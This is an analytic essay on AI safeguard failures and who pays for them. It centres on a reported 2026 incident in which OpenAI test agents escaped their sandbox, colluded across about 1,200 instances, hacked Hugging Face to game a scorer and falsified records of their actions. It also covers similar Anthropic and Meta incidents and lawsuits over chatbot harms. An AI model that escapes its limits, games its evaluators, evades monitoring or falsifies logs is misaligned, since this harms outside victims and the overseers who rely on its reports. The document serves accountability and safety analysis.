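Officials learn about many weak safeguards from the companies that build them, so when a company misses a weakness, everyone else often misses it too. What the company knew also affects the remedy. If a developer did not know a safeguard could fail, better tests and wider sharing of results might prevent the next failure. If it knew and went ahead because waiting was expensive, more information would not have helped. That developer probably needs a stronger reason to stop, such as a penalty or an official with the power to intervene. Large companies often fall between these two cases because an employee notices a problem but the person who could stop the work never hears about it.

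### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI had deliberately switched off several safeguards. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were less likely than usual to refuse hacking requests and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that they lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its own products. OpenAI had a good reason to remove these safeguards, since a hacking test with the filters on mostly measures the filters. But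 removing them left OpenAI relying on the sandbox and on the staff and software monitoring it.

The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the agents could fetch software through a service inside OpenAI's network. On 8 July they began using a flaw in that service to reach the internet. They worked out that Hugging Face might have material about the test, found login details that its users had accidentally exposed online, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that Hugging Face found the agents had also accessed five customer datasets.

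Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion first, with the help of AI monitoring, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents breaking into the company's own systems. The staff connected the two intrusions on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

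OpenAI then let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

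Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not get them into the software. They soon found another way to produce the hidden data, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to fool.

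The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. A developer therefore cannot assume that an agent will stay within its limits just because it can identify them.

The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, and nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later. Their investigation therefore covered little of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, so the public account of what staff knew then comes mainly from OpenAI.

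### The warnings inside OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted several missed warnings in OpenAI's technical report. The table lists them alongside what the company later discovered.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board in early July |
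| 27 June | Agents were using the message board and a shared service to move through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had suffered an attack | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
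| 19–20 July | Agents had broken into OpenAI's systems and had Hugging Face login details | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

Some OpenAI staff had known since late May that agents could reach the internet without permission, and by 5 July others knew that agents had taken over a service between them and the internet. OpenAI did not know about the particular flaw that let the agents out in July. But resuming the tests on 7 July looks more like accepting a risk than being unaware of it, even if nobody at OpenAI understood how large the risk was.

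Pausing one test on 27 June would probably have delayed OpenAI by only a few days. Under the Hand formula, a company should take a precaution with so small a burden even if an escape seems unlikely. OpenAI does have a partial defence. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack something, so an alert about an attack may only mean that the test is working. Warnings are also easier to recognise afterwards, though OpenAI accepts that some of these warnings "could have triggered an earlier response".

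Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so it would not help OpenAI much to show that different employees held different pieces of the information. In California, however, a claimant can normally get punitive damages from a company only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct or approved it. This rule protects companies from punishment for one employee's bad decision, but it also gives senior managers a reason not to ask about warnings.

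Other evidence was in OpenAI's training records, which nobody had examined closely enough. When OpenAI reviewed them after the attack, it found that agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit the systems around them when their normal tools did not work. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time. The automated training process rewarded it for finishing the task, which made similar behaviour more likely.

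OpenAI could have looked for this behaviour earlier. It already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but used it mostly on internal coding agents and less on research tests. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

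That statement could help a claimant show that a better precaution was available and would have made a difference. But an alert had already reached OpenAI's staff on 27 June, and they let the test continue. Another alert would have helped only if they had responded differently. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and this instruction may matter as much as the new software.

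### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it watched its tests. No court has ruled on these allegations, which the state makes "based on information and belief", a common legal phrase for facts that a claimant does not know first-hand.

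The Hugging Face attack may not have been entirely predictable. One of the outside investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If it surprised a specialist who studies this kind of risk, OpenAI can argue that its own staff could not have predicted it either. But the legal test is usually whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Even without predicting that 700 agents would cooperate, one could foresee that a model skilled at hacking might get out of a sandbox, especially after other agents had already done so.

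The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic loss of control. Their warning shows that people inside the company were worried, but it is weak evidence about the July tests because it concerns the speed of AI progress in general. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July are much better evidence.

### More than 80 losses of control

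According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents, at most about a third (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*).

Bonta's press release refers to at least 80 "cyber incidents", but not all of them are alleged to be attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Rijo points out that the complaint describes only some of the losses of control as attacks on outsiders. The alleged cases include access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Others may have been much less serious, since an agent that opened a harmless web page during a supposedly offline test would also have escaped its limits.

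The public cannot tell how many incidents were serious without a description of each. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. It may have good reasons to withhold the technical details of an unfixed flaw, but it could still publish the date of each incident, whether it affected an outsider and how long the agents were out of control.

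### Nuisance, deception and penalties

California makes two legal claims against OpenAI. It alleges that the company made misleading statements about safety and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission, violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a polluted river or a blocked road. California argues that unsafe AI testing similarly endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

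OpenAI's knowledge may matter more to the state's nuisance claim than to its claim over misleading statements. For misleading statements, the state normally has to show only that they were likely to deceive the public, even if OpenAI believed them. In a 2017 nuisance case, a California appeals court largely upheld a judgment against three paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI could reply that the paint remained on people's walls, whereas OpenAI has closed the routes its agents used. The state alleges that the danger continues because OpenAI keeps developing and testing more powerful models.

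The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named organisations, the penalties would total $400,000. According to the complaint, OpenAI received $40 billion from the investment company SoftBank in 2025, so a penalty of that size would have little effect on its finances.

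The total could be far larger if the court counted each person who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation. One million violations would cost each organisation $2.5 billion, although a judge might consider that excessive. California could therefore collect much more for what OpenAI said about its safeguards than for their failures. That might discourage companies from making false promises, but it might also encourage them to say less about safety.

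Court orders may matter more than the money. The state wants a judge to stop the alleged unlawful practices and require OpenAI to remove the danger, which could mean rules for how the company tests its models. A judge can impose such rules without a new law, but they would bind only OpenAI, and a court has fewer technical experts than a specialist regulator.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out over a problem all the major AI developers had found, CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

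The complaint about being singled out has some merit, but TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reported that Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. Other states were investigating OpenAI too. Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI's attack is also the best documented, partly because OpenAI published so much about it. If regulators always start with the company that has disclosed the most, other companies will disclose less.

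The argument could work against OpenAI as a legal defence, because if every major developer has the same problem, a court may find it easier to believe that OpenAI should have expected it. A similar excuse failed for the tugboat owner in 1932. OpenAI would have a better defence if it showed that careful companies took the same precautions and still failed to stop such attacks, which might mean that reasonable care was not enough to prevent this one.

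The industry's usual precautions may not be very strong. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). California's complaint against OpenAI says the company reported in early October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*), so OpenAI will struggle to call any later failure of that monitoring unexpected.

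### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic explained that the test instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests had left the internet connected, so Claude had not needed to escape. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had deliberately switched off its hacking safeguards.

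Anthropic apparently did not know the connection was open, but that is a weak excuse because checking was easy. Before the tests began, someone could have tried to load an ordinary website from inside the test environment. The incidents ran from April to July, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic and its partner each seem to have relied on the other to get the settings right, which can also happen between a developer and a deployer.

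Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed one. The company used AI agents to look through 141,000 test records and found three. It later widened the search to 481 million records and announced a fourth on 9 September, Infosecurity Magazine reported. In the wider search, an automated scan flagged 9.2 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic says it found no other cases as serious, but that conclusion depends partly on one of its own models reviewing other Claude models' behaviour. An outside reviewer could at least check it by reading a random sample of the records.

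Anthropic also changed its explanation. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, in July the company mainly blamed the faulty setup and said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Disconnecting the internet would have fixed most of the problem if the July explanation had been right, but the September one means Anthropic also has to change how its models behave, because a customer's agent could ignore similar evidence while working on real systems.

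The correction came 41 days after the first disclosure, beyond SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. A fast report can warn others, but its explanation of the cause may be wrong. Regulators should therefore ask for an early notice, then a fuller report once the company has had time to investigate.

Two further cases suggest that the problem extends beyond one company or one kind of mistake. Meta has also said that one of its models hacked real systems during testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AISI reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of AISI's tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a software flaw or faulty connection can't explain what it did.

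METR wants independent investigators to look into the causes of such incidents. They would ask which safeguards were on, whether training had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take months and would need access to training records, which OpenAI's outside investigators were not asked to examine.

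### What business customers understood

Businesses knew little at first. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The interviews took place before ChatGPT existed and before businesses began giving language models access to their databases, so they cannot show how well prepared businesses are now.

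Security chiefs were paying attention to AI security by the summer of 2026. On 27 July, less than a week after OpenAI's announcement, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) for companies that run AI agents. Hundreds of security chiefs had reviewed it. But these reviewers were the people most likely to follow AI security, and reading about an attack is much easier than testing whether one's own agents could carry one out.

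Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an unexpected problem the company had as a customer of leading commercial models. Its staff first tried to use the models to investigate the attack, which required submitting large amounts of the attackers' code. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from a hacker, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers.

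Hugging Face knows far more about AI than most businesses, but it still did not anticipate that a safeguard could block its urgent work. Customers tend to ask whether a safeguard will let something dangerous through, and may not think to ask what it will block. Hugging Face could have found this weakness itself by running a practice investigation before it needed a real one.

### What a customer cannot find by testing

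Other weaknesses are almost invisible from outside the developer. The table lists several that the July incidents brought to light.

| What a customer needs to know | Why its own tests may miss it | What the developer could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Whether training rewarded the model for exceeding its limits | It sees only the finished model | Findings from reviews of training records |
| How often rare failures occur | It cannot run enough tests | The number of failures and the number of trials |
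| How much protection comes from the developer's own app | Its product uses different instructions and tools | Results with and without those protections |
| Whether the model falsifies records of its actions | It may rely on those same records | Any known methods of falsification |
| Whether the model has escaped during testing | The escape happened on somebody else's computers | A list of incidents |

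Whether a company sees a rare failure depends mainly on how many tasks it runs. If an agent seriously exceeds its authority once in every 100,000 tasks, a business that tests it on 1,000 tasks has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing this happen. A developer that runs 10 million tasks should expect to see about 100 cases, provided its monitoring recognises them. If 500 businesses each ran 1,000 different tests and shared the results, they could expect to see about five cases, but competitors seldom share failures and may not be using the same version of the model.

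A deployer can catch more failures by testing the situations in which they are most likely. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the test's 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. A hotel chain could therefore give its booking agent an impossible task, such as finding a room in a full hotel, and see whether it reports the problem or cancels another guest's reservation. The chain should run this test in a copy of the booking system. It should also give the agent plenty of time, because OpenAI found that agents became more likely to exceed their limits the longer they worked.

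The difference between a developer's own app and a customer's product is harder to test. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its own products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside its task. A business that builds its own agent with other instructions and tools cannot assume it has the same protection. To find out, it would need OpenAI to publish results for a model with only basic instructions, and then compare its own agent's test results with those.

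False records could mislead even a careful deployer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had developed a way to disguise which commands they had run. About 7 per cent of the records the researchers evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. These agents were trying to fool an automated scorer in an unusual test, so the figure is not an estimate of how often a shop's chatbot would do the same. A deployer can protect itself by keeping a separate record, which the agent cannot change, of what happens in its databases and payment systems.

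Developers have some good reasons not to disclose everything. A detailed account of an escape could help an attacker, and training methods are valuable trade secrets. To protect those secrets, OpenAI limited the outside investigators to 30 direct excerpts from its models' reasoning. But a customer deciding whether to give an agent access to its payments system needs to know that the model has attacked outside systems, in what circumstances, and whether the developer has tested the fix. It does not need the code behind an attack. A large bank may be able to insist on those facts about attacks before signing a contract, but a small business will probably learn them only if the developer publishes them.

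## Who has paid so far

Critics of the AI industry often say that the public absorbs the cost when a safeguard fails. Some mean that taxpayers pay, through police, hospitals and schools, while others mean that victims and their families bear the loss themselves. The table lists some of the best-known cases. "Alleged" means that no court has yet decided whether the claimant's account is true.

| Case | Safeguard at issue | Who suffered harm | Who has paid | Status in December 2026 |
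|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Accuracy of a customer service chatbot | A passenger | Air Canada, C$812.02 | Decided in 2024 |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Driver monitoring, and limits on where Autopilot would work | Two people standing outside the car, one of whom died | The driver, in a private settlement; no reported payment by Tesla | Decided by a jury in 2025; trial judge upheld the verdict in 2026; Tesla said it would appeal |
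| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Age checks and reporting tools | A 14-year-old user and his family | Undisclosed | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and the coordinated California cases | Refusals and crisis responses in long conversations | Users and their families, and a woman killed by her son | No reported payment by OpenAI | Alleged |
| Tumbler Ridge school shooting suits | Monitoring, account bans and reports to police | Pupils, staff, families and the town | Victims, and Canadian taxpayers | Alleged |
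| *Doe v. OpenAI* | Account bans and handling of abuse reports | A woman whose former boyfriend stalked her | The victim | Alleged |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Accuracy of AI search summaries | A solar company | The solar company, by its own account | Alleged; no reported ruling on the merits |
| Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies and Florida's against OpenAI | Age checks, filters and claims about safety | Residents, especially children | No reported payment by either company | Alleged |

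Air Canada, a deployer, made the only payment here whose size is public. No developer has reported paying anyone in the alleged cases, so the victims are bearing their own losses, and in British Columbia taxpayers are bearing some too. This supports the critics for now, but most of these lawsuits are less than 18 months old, and injury cases against large companies often take several years.

### Users and their families

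Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful help and encouragement, and that OpenAI failed to warn parents of dangers it knew about.

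According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue in part that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. California courts have used this test since the 1970s. It suits the Raines because a jury can judge how a homework assistant should respond to a suicidal child without knowing how OpenAI trained it. If a court thinks the technology is too complex for ordinary expectations, it can instead weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and OpenAI would then have to prove that the benefits were greater.

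OpenAI blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm and tell users not to rely on the chatbot as their only source of facts. The company also says that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that it urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Those referrals could help either side, because they suggest both that the safeguard often worked and that the conversations went on after repeated signs that a child was in danger.

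The terms of use are a weaker defence because forbidding a foreseeable use does not normally excuse a defect, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to users who mention suicide. California also lets minors, or the heirs of a minor who has died, cancel most contracts.

At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate *Raine* with similar cases against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) gives the number of cases as 12, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) as 13. In the order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Murphy declined to include one case for now, which may explain the difference.

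Coordination puts the cases before one judge, so the families can share documents and expert witnesses, but each family must still prove what caused its own loss. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the request for coordination described eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Other claimants say ChatGPT reinforced their delusions. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the claimants, expects three suits it filed in October to join the group. One of them is over the death of a 15-year-old boy.

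National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. To use this defense, OpenAI would have to argue that text generated by its own model counts as someone else's content.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. According to one claimant in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account in June 2025 for planning gun violence. OpenAI closed the account, but she opened another, which the company says it did not discover until after the shooting.

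The claimants allege that OpenAI's investigators considered her a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that executives concerned with the company's image overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part. OpenAI's leadership had said the case did not meet its threshold for a "credible and imminent" threat, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police.

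If the claimants are right, the software and the reviewers both did their jobs but the company mishandled their warning, so a better filter would not have helped. The ban was also a weak safeguard, since she could get around it by opening a second account.

OpenAI can fairly say that reporting every alarming conversation has drawbacks. If reviewers reported 1,000 users a year as credible threats, and two of them were going to attack someone, the police would investigate 998 people who were not. Some users might also stop confiding violent thoughts to anyone. A court could still decide that preventing a school shooting outweighs these drawbacks, but that depends on how accurate the reviewers are, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence of their accuracy.

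American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's supreme court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. OpenAI is not its users' therapist, but its staff had reviewed the conversations, and the company could close accounts and sometimes reported threats, so the claimants have a reasonable argument for extending the rule to it.

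The plaintiffs also have to prove causation. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* quotes the province's claim that one call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy". The usual test is whether the call probably would have prevented it, which depends on what the police would have found and done eight months before the shooting.

### Who is paying in British Columbia

The province and the local school district sued OpenAI on 21 September 2026, after 37 suits by victims, families and witnesses. They want OpenAI to pay for a new secondary school and the emergency response, among other costs. The old school never reopened. According to the complaint, the federal and provincial governments have committed $100 million each for new construction.

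This is the clearest example in the table of taxpayers bearing a loss. Even if the province wins, it may not recover all its costs, because American courts often refuse to let governments charge wrongdoers for ordinary emergency services. The cost of a new school is easier to distinguish from routine public spending, though OpenAI could argue that the old building was still usable.

The province's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The attorney general said the company had made "no meaningful efforts" to address the harm (Sharma, 2026). Kwon said OpenAI would continue to engage in good faith.

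The two sides are now arguing over which country should hear the cases. OpenAI argues that courts in British Columbia are best placed to consider the role of local police, mental health care, firearms rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province replied that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal reviews, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

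The choice of court could greatly affect what OpenAI pays. Canada's Supreme Court caps damages for pain and suffering, now at nearly C$500,000. British Columbia's wrongful death law lets parents recover financial losses but not damages for grief, so a court may award very little for the death of a 12-year-old. California juries can award parents far more for the loss of a child's companionship, though a California court could keep the cases and still apply British Columbia's law.

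On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs with limited redactions, such as advice on weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law in opposing the release, but the province wanted the logs unsealed. The ruling will let outsiders see how ChatGPT responded, but it does not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

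### Other victims who were not users

The coordinated California cases include one brought for Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for reinforcing the son's delusions. OpenAI also faces suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI argues in those suits that a chatbot company is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. The claimants amended their suits, and OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss them again.

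In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write clinical-looking reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous, then sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she says OpenAI closed his account after flagging it for activity involving mass-casualty weapons, but restored it the next day after a human review. She also says OpenAI called her report of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action.

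*Tarasoff* fits her case better than it fits Tumbler Ridge, because she says that the man named people he was targeting in his conversations and that she had warned OpenAI herself. She wants punitive damages and changes to ChatGPT. On 13 April, four days after she sued, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until at least 6 May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required almost nothing new of it, but a quick order like this may protect a stalking victim better than money several years later.

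### A false accusation and an invented refund

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, sued Google for defamation in 2025 because Google's AI search summaries had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result, and it wants more than $100 million. Google has said that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it corrected this one quickly.

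In an earlier case, Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the answer, ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and Walters had not shown that he lost anything. Wolf River faces similar obstacles, but it has a stronger case if it can prove that customers believed the summary and left because of it. Its losses could still be hard to measure, since some customers cancel for other reasons.

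*Moffatt v. Air Canada* was much simpler. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, an argument the tribunal called "remarkable". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page over another.

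Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The conversation took place in 2022, so the chatbot was probably not built on a modern language model. The decision also does not bind other courts. Still, the case is an example of a deployer paying for its chatbot's mistake. If an outside company supplied the chatbot, the public does not know whether Air Canada recovered any of the money from it.

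### What the states want

Early in 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot. It alleges that Character.AI's age checks and content filters were ineffective or easy to bypass, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Kentucky wants civil penalties, the surrender of profits, and a court order to change the company's practices.

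On 1 June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General (2026) accuses the company of deceptive marketing and of creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The state says, for example, that OpenAI's advertising of ChatGPT for health questions did not mention that the chatbot can be wrong. For the marketing claim, the state does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is one of the hardest parts of the families' cases.

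Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports large identical passages in the complaints, which the states filed separately but with the same lawyers. Iowa added a claim over OpenAI's testing of agents, a month before California sued over the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the eight states want penalties, damages and any profits from young users who came to harm.

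State lawsuits against AI companies could move some of the cost from taxpayers to developers, but they may do little for individual victims because civil penalties usually go to the government. In 1998 American tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years, and the states spent only a small share of it on preventing smoking or helping people quit. If states win large sums from AI companies, legislators could reserve part of the money for victims who cannot afford to sue.

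### How contracts move losses

Before anything goes wrong, most customers have already agreed to limit what they can recover. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was higher, so somebody who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240. Anthropic's 2025 terms had the same $100 minimum but counted only six months of payments. Both companies also disclaimed any promise of accuracy.

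Business customers usually get a higher liability cap, based on a year's fees. A firm that spent $6,000 on a model and lost $200,000 when its agent deleted a database could recover at most $6,000 from the developer, and only if it showed that the developer was legally responsible. Businesses cut off from Claude Fable 5 in June would probably have faced a similar limit. Usually only large customers can negotiate a higher cap.

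Developers offer business customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the cost if somebody else sues the customer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft offer it mainly for copyright and other intellectual property claims. If a novelist sues a business for publishing model output that copies her work, the developer will usually pay, but if she sues because the output libels her, the business will usually have to pay. OpenAI can also refuse to cover a copyright claim if the customer switched off or ignored relevant safety features.

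| Who suffers the loss | Does the developer's cap apply? | Does the developer cover claims against them? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Usually, but often not for serious injury | No |
| Business customer | Usually | Mainly for intellectual property |
| The business's own customers | No, but the business may set its own cap | No |
| Third party | No | No |

The law limits these terms. California does not let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or wilful harm, and British law does not let a business limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Caps are more likely to hold for purely financial losses, which the EU's Product Liability Directive mostly leaves out. A small deployer can therefore be liable to its customers for a whole loss and recover almost none of it from the developer. Its insurer may not cover the loss either if the policy excludes AI.

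Third parties never agreed to a liability cap, so the families in Tumbler Ridge can ask for their full losses. Disclaimers can still weaken the claims of people who never accepted them. Walters had no contract with OpenAI, but the company's warnings to the journalist helped defeat his claim.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on an individual employee. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system, even if that person had little control over it. She compares this to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

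On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. A few months before the crash, it had also cut the staff in each car from two to one.

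Investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety planning and supervision of drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. They charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash.

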